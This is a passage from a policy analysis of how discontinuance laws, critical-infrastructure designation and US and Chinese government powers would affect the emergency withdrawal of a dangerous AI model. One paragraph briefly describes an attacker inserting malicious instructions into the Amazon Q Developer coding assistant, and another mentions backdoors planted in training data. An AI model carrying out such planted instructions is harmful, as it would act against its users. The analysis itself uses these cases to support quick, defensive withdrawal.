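2. It applies to the FCC and describes the services that customers could use instead.
3. The FCC publishes a notice, and customers, states and anyone else affected can object.
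4. If the FCC does nothing, the carrier gets its permission automatically, normally on the 31st day after the notice. The FCC can stop the clock at any point to look more closely.

When it does look closely, the FCC balances five factors, the first three of which appear in FCC's *Technology Transitions, Policies and Rules Governing Retirement of Copper Loops*:

- what it would cost the carrier to continue;
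- how much people need the service in general;
- how much they need the particular facilities;
- whether adequate alternatives exist;
- whether those alternatives would cost customers more.

The FCC normally lets a carrier end a service unless customers could not get a reasonable substitute from another carrier or the public would be harmed in some other way. In 2005 KMC Telecom applied to end services that it said it could no longer fund. The FCC approved the application on the basis that KMC would keep them running past its planned closing date of 5 December and into January, so that customers had time to move (FCC 2005).

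Carriers that the FCC classes as dominant, broadly those with market power, have had to wait 60 days for automatic approval. In March 2026 the FCC voted to cut this to 31 days in *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026). When it published the reform in April, it postponed the 31-day rule until a date it would announce later. Other parts of the reform took effect on 20 May.

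The FCC rarely refuses carriers permission to stop a service. Since 2013 it has received about 12 applications a year from dominant carriers. People objected to roughly a tenth of them. The FCC removed only three from automatic approval, and it later approved all three.

These figures leave out the carriers that never applied, so they may understate how much section 214 deters withdrawal. The FCC created a special test in 2016 for carriers replacing old telephone lines with newer technology, and the first application under it arrived nearly eight years later. Carriers used a second, supposedly easier test eight times in almost seven years. The FCC concluded that the tests had discouraged carriers from applying. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, cites one provider that reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. Carr was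 arguing for deregulation, and the company would presumably have spent some of that money anyway, but the figure suggests that the rule can be expensive for carriers even though nearly every application succeeds.

The FCC nevertheless declined to abolish the requirement for carriers generally. It reasoned that without applications and objections, it could not check whether customers had a replacement or could still call emergency services.

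### Railways and gas pipelines

When an American railway asks to abandon a line, the Surface Transportation Board weighs the railway's losses against the harm to the businesses and towns along the route. The losses include what the railway could have earned by using the money and equipment elsewhere. A local business or town can keep the line open by offering to buy it or to cover the losses. Such offers make sense when the railway's only reason for leaving is money. If an AI developer wanted to shut down a dangerous model, a customer's offer to pay for keeping it running would cover the developer's loss without making the model any safer.

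Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act forbids a gas company to abandon its facilities or services without the federal regulator's approval. The regulator must find either that the gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing or that the "public convenience or necessity" permits the company to stop. In *United Gas Pipe Line v. McCombs* (1979), the Supreme Court held that producers still had a duty to sell gas interstate even though deliveries had stopped years earlier, when everyone thought the gas had run out. New gas had since been found, and nobody had obtained permission to stop.

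Neither law's test centres on the safety of the service, which other regulators handle. The US Department of Transportation, for example, can order the operator of a hazardous pipeline to suspend its use, and can skip the prior hearing if delay would probably cause serious harm. Although a gas company needs permission to stop service, the government can shut the pipeline without going through the company's application process.

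### The J.H. Campbell coal plant

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan can generate about 1,500 megawatts (Klass and Owen, *The President and the Power Grid*, 2026). Its owner, the utility Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025 and replace it with other sources. The state of Michigan and the regional grid operator, MISO, had both approved the plan (Michigan Public, *Michigan coal power plant, set to close more than a year ago*, 2026). So the company had already done what discontinuance laws usually require.

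On 23 May 2025, eight days before the plant was due to close, the US energy secretary ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep it available for 90 days. He used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Department of Energy order a company, without notice or a hearing, to generate or deliver electricity during an emergency. If an order conflicts with environmental law, it can last no more than 90 days, but the department can renew it any number of times. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) quotes the secretary's finding that parts of the Midwest faced "a shortage of electric energy" and of facilities to generate it.

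The department has renewed the order six times.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | First order |
| August and November 2025; February, May and August 2026 | Five further orders |
| 11 September 2026 | A federal appeals court sets aside the first order |
| Mid-November 2026 | Seventh order, which runs until 12 February 2027 |
| 4 December 2026 | The appeals court refuses to reconsider its ruling |

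The department issued 21 orders under this power between 1977 and 2024, all in response to short-term crises such as storms, and 61 in the two years since, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. It has used the power to keep seven plants open past their retirement dates. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) reports that grid operators had not requested the first two orders of this kind, for plants in Michigan and Pennsylvania, and had not identified a reliability risk when they approved the plants' closures.

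The government argues that the plant has proved its worth. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, claims in T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order* that orders like this one probably saved hundreds of American lives, and the department points out that Campbell produced over 650 megawatts every day during a severe winter storm in January 2026. But a plant that is available and cheap to run at the time will usually run, so its output doesn't show whether there would have been blackouts without it.

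Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping the Campbell coal plant open at $259 million by the end of June 2026, after subtracting $239 million in revenue from the plant, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). That is about $650,000 a day, close to the estimate of more than $600,000 from environmental groups in CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*. Inside Climate News reported that a company lawyer told the court in May that the net cost was $43 million, which is hard to reconcile with the later filing unless the lawyer's figure covered a much shorter period. Electricity customers bear most of the cost.

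Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several public interest groups challenged the first order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The government's lawyer argued, as S&P Global reported, that the secretary need not wait for a blackout before acting, and the three judges agreed that an emergency can begin before the harm does. They gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that would cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now. But they held that an emergency must require an immediate response from the department itself because the responsible state will not act in time. The department had shown only that a shortage was possible, not how likely or severe it would be, and MISO, Michigan and federal regulators all had other ways to deal with one.

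The court set aside the first order almost 16 months after the department issued it and long after it had expired, and the plant kept running. The court's reasoning seems to apply to the later orders too, and the law firm Benesch expects it to expose more than 40 similar orders to challenge (*D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority*, 2026). But the department issued a seventh order while it was asking for a rehearing. The court refused the rehearing (Goldberg, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*, 2026), which leaves the department the option of going to the Supreme Court.

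Consumers Energy was closing Campbell over several years to save money and modernise, so the closure would not have been an emergency withdrawal. The case matters because a government used an emergency power to prevent a withdrawal that the owner, the state and the grid operator all wanted. The owner obeyed, and had good reason to, because section 202(c) protects a company from liability for complying with an order even if a court later overturns it.

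The order to keep old generating capacity running also affected its replacements. According to Utility Dive, a lawyer for the challengers told the judges that the open-ended order "crowds out other investment", because nobody can plan new capacity without knowing whether 1,560 megawatts of old capacity will stay. The court accepted much the same point about distorted prices. The same could happen with an AI model if customers believed the government would always keep it running. Fewer would pay for a backup, and withdrawing the model would become harder every year.

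### What the law requires of AI and cloud companies now

No law in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to require an AI developer or a cloud company to get permission before it ends a service. Section 214 of the Communications Act applies to telecommunications carriers, and American law defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. A chatbot's answer is new content, and a cloud company mostly stores and processes data, so neither the developer nor the cloud company is acting as a carrier. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act covers electricity.

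The exit duties in DORA, the Data Act and the UK regime govern only how a service ends, so a developer could comply with all of them and still retire any model.

Governments can sometimes order a particular company to continue, though. British financial regulators can direct a critical third party to act or to refrain from acting, so they could perhaps tell a cloud company to keep hosting a model that banks relied on. The Australian minister can also give both kinds of direction under section 32. In the United States, the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, has let presidents require companies to put defence orders first. A president might try to use it to keep a model available to the armed forces, but it creates no general duty to serve the public.

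AI and cloud providers are free to stop serving customers unless a government specifically requires them to continue. This freedom is an advantage for emergency withdrawal, but utility regulation could remove it.

### Proposals to regulate AI as a utility

*Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) argued that some AI applications have the economics of a natural monopoly. Building the system costs a great deal, serving one more user costs little, and each user's data can improve the product, so the largest firm tends to extend its lead. Governments have traditionally regulated the companies that hold natural monopolies in water and electricity.

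Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) extended the argument to the whole supply chain, from chips to applications, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They draw on American law governing networks, platforms and utilities. Their tools include structural separation, which would stop a company that owns one layer from competing in another; nondiscrimination rules, which would make a cloud company treat similar customers alike; and a public option, in which the government itself would provide computing capacity.

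None of these tools alone requires a company to get permission before it stops a service. Structural separation might even make withdrawal easier. A cloud company that owned no models would lose less by removing one, and its customers could probably switch models more easily because the company would have no reason to favour any of them. Hospitals could move to a public cloud if a private one failed them.

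A nondiscrimination rule is closer to an obligation to serve. A cloud company under such a rule might have to explain why it disconnected one developer and kept another, and the disconnected developer would have grounds to sue. A good rule would let the company justify its choice by showing that the disconnected developer posed a greater danger. The company would still need evidence, and in the first hours of an emergency it may have only a suspicion.

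Regulation that goes further than these proposals poses a larger risk. If a regulator set the price of AI services or made developers serve unprofitable customers, developers would want to drop those customers, and the regulator would probably ask for control over exit, as happened with telephones. Advocates of utility regulation should say whether they also want discontinuance approval, because it does not follow automatically from the other tools.

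### A developer that wants to withdraw its own model

Suppose Congress extended section 214 to AI models without changing it, and the FCC's 31-day rule applied. On Monday 1 March 2027, Modelco, the fictional developer from the earlier example, discovers that its main model will help almost anyone break into power companies. That afternoon, it writes to its customers and applies to withdraw the model.

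Under the March 2026 reform, FCC staff have ten business days to publish the notice or ask for missing information, so the notice could appear as late as 15 March. Customers then have 15 days to object, until 30 March. If nobody suspends the countdown, Modelco gets its permission on 15 April, 45 days after the discovery. The same rule would barely affect routine retirements, since the notice Anthropic gave for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was long enough to cover a 45-day application.

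The FCC might also take the application off the automatic track, and the five factors would then give Modelco little help. Modelco makes money on the model, so it would lose none by continuing. Customers need the service. Whether adequate alternatives exist depends on how deeply banks and hospitals have built the model into their work. Permission comes quickly if the model is easy to replace but becomes doubtful if thousands of organisations depend on it. The danger to power companies isn't one of the five factors. The FCC could consider it under the broad words "public convenience and necessity", but it would have to go beyond its usual test.

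Milder measures would raise the same problem, because the law also applies when a carrier reduces or impairs its service. Modelco might retrain the model to refuse questions about hacking, or limit how many requests each customer can make. A security firm that uses the model to test its clients' defences could complain that either change made the service worse for it.

Modelco could switch the model off and argue afterwards, because it controls the servers and the FCC cannot turn them back on. But section 214 lets any interested party, including a customer, ask a court for an injunction against an unlawful discontinuance, according to OpenJurist's *47 USC 214*. A judge would probably hesitate to order a company to restore a model that helps people attack the power grid, especially if the company's engineers testified to the danger. Modelco may, however, have only a few alarming test results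 and no victim, while the customer can show exactly how much money it is losing.

All of this concerns a withdrawal that Modelco chooses. If a government judged the model dangerous and ordered Modelco to stop, discontinuance approval would not need to apply, and a well-drafted law would say so. The two kinds of withdrawal are easy to confuse when discussing utility regulation. A country could have both strict exit rules and a fast shutdown power, as the United States does for gas pipelines. But the developer will often know about a danger first, and if it has to wait for permission to withdraw or a government order, the exit rules have slowed the party best placed to act quickly.

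### How exceptions for safety have worked

A legislature could write a safety exception into a duty to keep serving. Several of the older laws have one or have developed one in practice, with mixed results.

Section 214's emergency exception probably would not cover a developer that has come to fear a working model and switches it off. The exception lets a carrier stop service first and apply for permission up to 65 days later, with permission running from the day it applies unless the FCC objects within 15 days. But the FCC defines an emergency as a stoppage caused by conditions beyond the carrier's control, and the developer would have chosen to stop. Cable theft meets that definition, and it led to 11 such applications from established local carriers in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

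American railways can suspend service on an unsafe line by declaring an embargo, which needs no prior approval and can take effect within hours of finding damaged track. A railway that wants to abandon a line could misuse this power by neglecting the track, declaring it unsafe and never repairing it. The regulator and the courts therefore consider how long the embargo has lasted, what repairs would cost and whether the railway intended to resume service. If they conclude that the railway had in fact abandoned the line, customers can claim damages. An AI developer that only wanted its computing capacity back could misuse a safety exception in the same way, by describing an old model as dangerous.

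The obligation to serve has been stricter. Union Pacific, one of the largest American railways, did not want to carry chlorine long distances through big cities, because a leak could kill many people. In 2009 the Surface Transportation Board ruled that it had to quote rates for the shipments anyway. Chlorine was legal to ship, federal rules covered how to do so safely, and the railway could not substitute its own view of the risk. An AI developer could lose the same argument if its model met every official standard and only the developer thought it too dangerous to sell.

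California's electricity rules come closest to what an AI exception would need. The state's utilities may cut power to whole districts in high winds to keep their lines from starting wildfires. The utility decides, and the state regulator judges afterwards whether the decision was reasonable. The regulator rejected a shutoff plan from the San Diego utility in 2009, set terms for shutoffs in 2012, and extended those terms to the other large private utilities in 2018. In October 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric cut off more than 700,000 homes and businesses, some of them for days. The regulator later penalised it $106 million for mishandling that autumn's shutoffs, including failing to warn customers, some of whom relied on medical equipment at home.

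So a company with a duty to serve can lawfully stop because the service itself is dangerous, and can do so early enough to prevent harm. California's utilities also had strong reasons to use this exception to their duty, since they can owe enormous sums if their lines start a fire. An AI developer whose model helped a stranger commit a crime might face much less liability, and would then lose more by withdrawing the model than by waiting.

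An AI exception modelled on California's would let a developer withdraw a model at once if it reasonably believed that the model could cause serious harm. The developer would have to tell the regulator within a day or so and explain its evidence. It would also need protection from customers' claims for breach of contract, which the British regime already gives to a provider that follows certain regulators' directions. If the later review of a withdrawal is too strict, a developer with ambiguous evidence will keep the model running to avoid a penalty. If the review is too lenient, developers will be able to use the exception for almost any withdrawal, and customers who depend on the service will lose the protection that the legislature meant to give them. For AI models, it seems better to err toward leniency, because customers can usually replace a model faster than they can replace a railway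 or a power line, and a developer can restore a wrongly withdrawn model the next day.

Even a generous exception would not settle what happens when a government orders the provider to continue. In August 2005 the energy company Mirant shut its Potomac River coal plant in Virginia after a study found that its emissions could push the local air past federal health limits. Washington, D.C.'s utility regulator feared blackouts and appealed to the Department of Energy. In December the department used section 202(c) to order Mirant to run the plant when a main transmission line into the city was out of service and to keep it ready otherwise.

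Congress has since made such orders easier to obey. According to POWER, a 2015 amendment lets them temporarily override environmental permits, and a company is not liable for breaking environmental law in order to comply. The department can use this power narrowly. In November 2026 it renewed an order for a unit at the Wagner power plant in Maryland. The unit may burn fuel oil for only 438 hours a year and had used them all. The regional grid operator had asked for the order, and the owner did not object. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports that the unit may exceed its limit only in defined grid conditions and must stop when the emergency ends.

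## The United States and the dispute over adding AI to its sixteen sectors

The US energy secretary could keep a Michigan coal plant open because an electricity law lets him give such orders. The general US law on critical infrastructure contains no similar power. Companies in a critical sector get help and attention from federal officials, but whether they have to obey those officials depends on the other laws that cover their industry. Designating AI as critical infrastructure could therefore help or hinder emergency withdrawal only to a limited extent.

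### A mostly voluntary system

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the Patriot Act of 2001. The definition is in section 5195c of title 42 of the US Code, which also states a national policy that any disruption of critical infrastructure should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable, and minimally detrimental". An emergency withdrawal is a deliberate disruption that might last for months. The policy doesn't bind any company, but an official who took it seriously would start from the view that services should stay up.

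Presidents choose the sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report by Congress's own research staff, lists 16 of them, each with at least one lead agency:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS), largely through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, nuclear |
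| DHS with another agency | Government facilities, transport |
| Defense | Defence industry |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

The lead agencies share information about threats, assess risks and offer free services. The owners decide whether to take part and how much to spend on security.

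An agency's power to give orders comes from a separate law. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, had the authority to regulate pipelines for years but relied on voluntary standards. It issued binding rules only after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast in 2021. CISA's program of security standards for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it, though chemicals remained a critical sector.

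The current list of sectors comes from National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden signed in April 2024. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, a council of 30 departments and agencies had considered adding sectors and reached the first consensus on the structure since 2013. The memorandum kept the 16 sectors.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 within 180 days and said that states should do more of the work. That month DHS also closed the advisory council that let companies and officials discuss weaknesses confidentially. A year later the Congressional Research Service was still waiting for the new policy documents, and the government was reportedly preparing a replacement for the council. No successor to NSM-22 appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the memorandum still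 seems to be the formal basis for the sectors, although the administration has said it wants something different.

### Cloud and AI under the current list

Cloud computing, data centres and AI have no sectors of their own, but the information technology sector covers hardware manufacturers, software developers, service providers and the internet. On a plain reading, this already includes Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and Anthropic's models. The campaign to designate AI is therefore largely a campaign to give it a separate sector, with its own lead agency and plans.

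Officials also single out particular companies or assets within the sectors. Section 9 of President Obama's 2013 Executive Order 13636 required the homeland security secretary to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects on a region or the whole country. The list could not include "commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services", which ruled out the operating system on an electricity company's computers even if the company itself was listed.

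The exemption was written long before ChatGPT and fits AI awkwardly. A chatbot for the public is plainly a consumer service. A model sold to businesses is probably a commercial product, but the cloud platform that runs it is, on a literal reading, neither a product nor a consumer service. A cloud company might therefore qualify for the list even if the developer of the most widely used model on its platform did not.

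NSM-22 extended this idea by requiring CISA to identify "systemically important entities", meaning organisations that control infrastructure whose failure could cause cascading national harm. The definition has no exemption for commercial technology. An AI developer could in principle already qualify, without a new sector, if officials accept that its models are critical infrastructure.

### CISA's test for a new sector

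In 2021 Congress told DHS to review the list of sectors. CISA responded with a four-part framework for judging a candidate:

1. It must be a collection of assets, systems or networks that provide common functions.
2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing laws and policies don't adequately manage the risks across the sector.
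4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

The non-profit ARI applied this framework to AI in August 2026 and concluded that AI qualifies. Some parts of its argument are much stronger than others.

ARI's AI sector has four components: models and their software, computing facilities, specialised hardware, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. It also includes the cables that connect AI data centres and the power plants on their sites. These parts work together to produce one service, but a building that runs Claude may also run a supermarket's payroll, and the same chips can serve both. Whether a machine fell within the sector would therefore depend on what customers were using it for at the time.

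ARI's comparison with space systems weakens the case for a separate AI sector. CISA had raised the possibility of separate sectors for space and the bioeconomy, but NSM-22 created neither. Senior officials said a space sector made no sense because space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors". ARI argues that AI differs from space because no existing regulator covers its risks, but this doesn't address the officials' reason. That reason applies to AI at least as well, since much of ARI's own evidence is that AI is spreading through finance, energy, defence and government.

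ARI's evidence on whether losing AI would be debilitating is mostly evidence of use. Federal contracts related to AI grew by almost 150% in the year to August 2023, reaching $675 million. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional programmers used AI tools every day. But an analyst who uses a chatbot daily may be able to work without one, a little more slowly. Some of the uses ARI cites would also continue if every frontier model were lost, since banks have used machine learning to detect fraud for over a decade.

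ARI is more convincing about faults that spread. A few developers train the models on which everyone else builds, often with overlapping data, so a flaw in one model can reach thousands of products. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. This is a good reason to worry about AI as infrastructure, but the danger is that a bad version will keep running, and Amazon's customers needed somebody to remove it quickly. The statutory definition focuses on the opposite problem, a system's "incapacity or destruction".

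Existing rules probably do leave a gap. American law has no general licensing requirement for AI models, and no federal agency is responsible for supervising them. But the gap is mainly a lack of regulatory powers, and designation wouldn't create any. ARI seems to recognise this, because it separately asks Congress to have CISA develop enforceable security standards with the industry. Those standards could apply to data centres and developers whether or not AI had its own sector.

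ARI also claims that AI companies would benefit from coordinating with the government. These companies share specific threats, such as the theft of model weights and "distillation", in which a rival queries a model many times and trains a copy on the answers. A 2013 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that cooperation worked best in sectors with strong trade associations and specific threats to individual members. Fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong communities of this kind. The AI industry would probably do better than most sectors.

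Still, designation doesn't guarantee that companies will coordinate, and they can coordinate without it. The food industry's information-sharing centre closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, even though food was a designated critical sector. The space industry, which wasn't one, set up its own centre in 2019.

### Who wants what

ARI wants CISA to lead the new sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote its report, told Johnson that CISA already manages eight other sectors and is used to problems that cross departments. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told him that at least frontier models will one day be covered, either in a new sector or in existing ones such as IT and telecoms. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which one would be in charge.

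Others focus on the physical infrastructure that AI depends on. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has addressed the security of data centres. Similarly, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, describes AI as a capability that infrastructure makes possible in GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He says that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", such as data centres and communications networks.

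Andersen's distinction would make emergency withdrawal easier than ARI's definition would. If only the data centre is critical, a developer can remove a model while the data centre keeps running and can host a safer one, so officials would have little reason to object. If the models themselves are critical, removing one interrupts critical infrastructure. Andersen's approach would still make it harder to close an entire data centre, but that is rarely the best way to stop a single model.

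He also wants CISA to focus less on whole sectors and more on its "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage. A new sector would then matter less, because officials would look for the few systems that hospitals or power grids can't operate without, whichever industry owned them. A regulator planning a withdrawal would find that list more useful than a sector that included every company offering a chatbot.

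Some industry lobbyists want designation without regulation, which American law can easily provide because the existing sectors largely work that way. The companies would get intelligence and free assistance without having to prepare for the removal of their own models. The government could ask for better preparation in return, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed for incident reporting.

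Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, doubt the concept of critical infrastructure itself. The government's record offers sceptics ample evidence. A DHS database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 by 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. States had nominated assets without clear criteria and had little reason to leave anything out. DHS later kept a far stricter list, with 1,404 assets in May 2021, but CISA and others told government auditors that its results were of little use.

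AI companies have the same incentive. A company loses little by being called critical when the label brings help and hardly any duties, so wanting the label is weak evidence that the country depends on the company. The concept is still useful because some systems clearly matter more than others in an emergency. But this incentive suggests that officials should find out who would be harmed by a model's removal, and how soon, instead of relying on the model's status.

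### The administration's course in 2026

The Trump administration has protected and promoted AI without making it a critical infrastructure sector. In June, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the president had ordered agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, and had called for deeper partnerships with AI companies. ARI expects these to be two of the main benefits of designation.

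In September the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with the industry on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The vice president spoke of working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. CISA's strategy to 2030, published in October, treats AI both as a technology to assess and deploy and as a source of threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026).

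The administration released its latest plan, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), on 25 November. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that it reorganises the government's cybersecurity teams under two White House councils. CISA, which lost many staff in 2025, has hired more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more. The reported measures do not include a new sector for AI.

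The plan also mentions Gold Eagle, a program that began in July and helps find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It aims partly to give private companies more access to advanced models. This may well make power and water companies safer, but will also make some of them dependent on the models. If a model used to repair thousands of weaknesses turned out to be dangerous, the government would have to consider how removing it would affect the infrastructure of companies it had encouraged to use the model.

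A government statement of 2 December, quoted in Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), mentions "super intelligence" developers, cloud providers and chip companies separately from "our critical infrastructure providers". This suggests that officials don't yet think of AI developers as critical infrastructure, though the statement was about encryption and wasn't meant to settle the question. The president could quickly add AI as a sector, because doing so takes only a new memorandum and no vote in Congress.

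### What designation would change for withdrawal

None of ARI's recommendations would give an agency the power to switch off a model. A designated AI sector would get a lead agency, a place in the national plan for managing risk, and intelligence about threats. These could speed up a withdrawal the developer already wants. If American intelligence agencies learned that a foreign state had stolen a model's weights or planted a backdoor in its training data, officials would know whom to call, and the company could act that day.

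ARI also expects designation to bring AI companies under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours once CISA's rules are final. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, companies would identify their own sector, and most large ones would be covered. A big AI developer in the IT sector might therefore have to report even without designation. In February 2026 DHS was still arranging meetings to hear objections to the rule. The duty concerns attacks on a company's systems, so a developer would not have to report that its model, without any breach, had told users how to make a biological weapon.

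Designation could also make withdrawal harder, even without new legal duties, because other authorities may act on the label. In March 2020 CISA published guidelines, which it described as advisory, on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure, to help states decide who could keep working during Covid-19 closures. Some business leaders and federal officials nevertheless cited them as authority for exempting workplaces from closure, and some states wrote them into their own rules, which gave them legal force there. A company that wanted to keep using a withdrawn model could likewise cite a federal designation to a state regulator or a judge.

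### Powers that could stop a service

Several American laws let the government give orders that might stop an AI system. The government can use all of them without designating AI as critical infrastructure, although designation could strengthen its case under one of them.

CISA can act fastest when federal agencies are using a dangerous product. DHS, acting through CISA, can issue binding directives to civilian agencies about the security of their computer systems. On Sunday 13 December 2020, after hackers had compromised SolarWinds' Orion, a program for managing networks, CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01, which required agencies to disconnect Orion immediately and report by noon the next day. Such a directive would suit an AI model that leaked government data or attacked the agency using it, but not one that endangered only the public. The directives don't bind private companies or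 cover military and intelligence networks, so most of the model's users would keep their access.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to giving the president a general power to shut down communications. Once he proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, he can close radio stations if he considers it necessary for national security. Closing wire communication facilities, which include the cables that carry most internet traffic, requires a proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States. He can also put either kind of facility under a government department's control, with compensation for the owner.

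The Act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services "incidental to" the transmission, so the cables running into a data centre seem clearly to qualify. It is more doubtful that the servers generating a chatbot's answers do. If the president could close only the cables, doing so would cut off every customer in the building, including any hospitals. In peacetime, this section would not let him close even the cables unless he proclaimed a threat of war because of an AI model.

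The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more flexible, and the government is more likely to use it to keep a model running. Title I lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, and wilfully refusing such an order is a crime. If a developer withdrew a model, the armed forces might therefore keep access while the public lost it. In February 2026, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift limits on military uses of Claude.

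The same title lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something or to divert its facilities to another use. In principle, an official could order a data centre to stop running a model and give the machines to a defence project. But the regulations reserve these orders for shortages that the government can't solve by giving its contracts priority. The company could fairly object that the government wanted to shut down the model and didn't need the machines.

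The Act defines national defence to include "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Its definition of critical infrastructure doesn't depend on the list of 16 sectors, so a president could already argue that an AI service qualifies. It would be easier to argue this if an earlier memorandum had designated AI as critical infrastructure. The argument would favour an order to keep the service running, since restoring infrastructure normally means turning it back on. ARI wants the lead agency to coordinate use of the Act, mainly to secure supply chains and speed up construction.

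Other parts of the Act let the government collect information. President Biden used them in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could learn from such reports that a model was dangerous.

Electricity law offers a less direct method. If the president declares a grid security emergency because of a cyberattack, a physical attack or a severe magnetic disturbance, the energy secretary can order the operators of critical power systems to take emergency measures. If an AI model were attacking the grid from an American data centre, he could perhaps order the local utility to cut the centre's power. ARI says that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, so the model and everything else running there would soon stop. ARI also warns that suddenly disconnecting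 very large data centres can destabilise a regional grid, so the utility might have to cut the power gradually.

The table applies these powers to the hacking model and the weapons model from the Australian and British examples. Both models are running in an American data centre whose owner refuses to act, and the United States is at peace.

| Power | Against the hacking model | Against the weapons model |
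|---|---|---|
| Sector designation | Warnings and technical help for the water company | Possibly a warning to the developer |
| CISA directive | Federal civilian agencies stop using it, if it threatens their systems | Probably unavailable |
| Section 706 | Unavailable for cables without a threat of war | The same |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps an order to divert the machines, with a weak legal case | The same |
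| Grid emergency order | Only if the grid is also under attack | Unavailable |

As in Europe, the police could seize the servers that run the hacking model. The weapons model is again the harder case, and here the American government has used export controls, which are separate from all of these laws. An export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two Claude models.

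## China's critical information infrastructure and state control of cloud and AI

Chinese officials have several laws they can use to stop a dangerous AI model. The state designates critical systems and supervises their operators, and it can also suspend online services it has not designated as critical. In the United States, the critical infrastructure system is mostly voluntary, so officials who want to stop a dangerous model have to find another law that applies.

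### Who decides what is critical

Critical information infrastructure (CII) is a legal category in China's Cybersecurity Law. Article 33 lists telecoms and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government, plus any other system whose damage, failure or data leak could severely endanger national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes the amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. Because a data leak counts, a system can be critical for the information it holds even if customers could easily do without the service.

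The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the procedure in regulations that have applied since September 2021. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), from a project at Stanford University, gives the steps:

1. The regulator of each sector writes rules for identifying CII and files them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules must consider how important a system is to the sector's core work, how much harm its failure would do, and the effect on other sectors.
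2. The regulator applies the rules and notifies each operator and the ministry of the result.
3. If a system changes a lot, its operator reports the change, and the regulator decides again within three months.

The regulations do not provide for a public list of CII. An operator knows that it runs CII, but its customers may not, and outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba's cloud or ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has been identified as CII. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China's Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) called the question of who would be designated one of the most consequential in Chinese technology policy.

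### What operators must do

Operators must build CII to support "stable and continuous operations". They need a dedicated security team with vetted staff, backups of important systems, emergency plans and regular drills. They must assess their risks at least once a year and report major incidents and threats to their sector regulator and the police. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, they must report serious incidents within an hour.

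Operators must also store personal information and important data from their mainland operations within mainland China, unless a security assessment allows them to send it abroad. This limits which replacements they can use in an emergency withdrawal. If a Chinese bank's AI model turned out to be dangerous, the bank could not send its customers' loan files to a model in Singapore that evening unless it had already passed the assessment.

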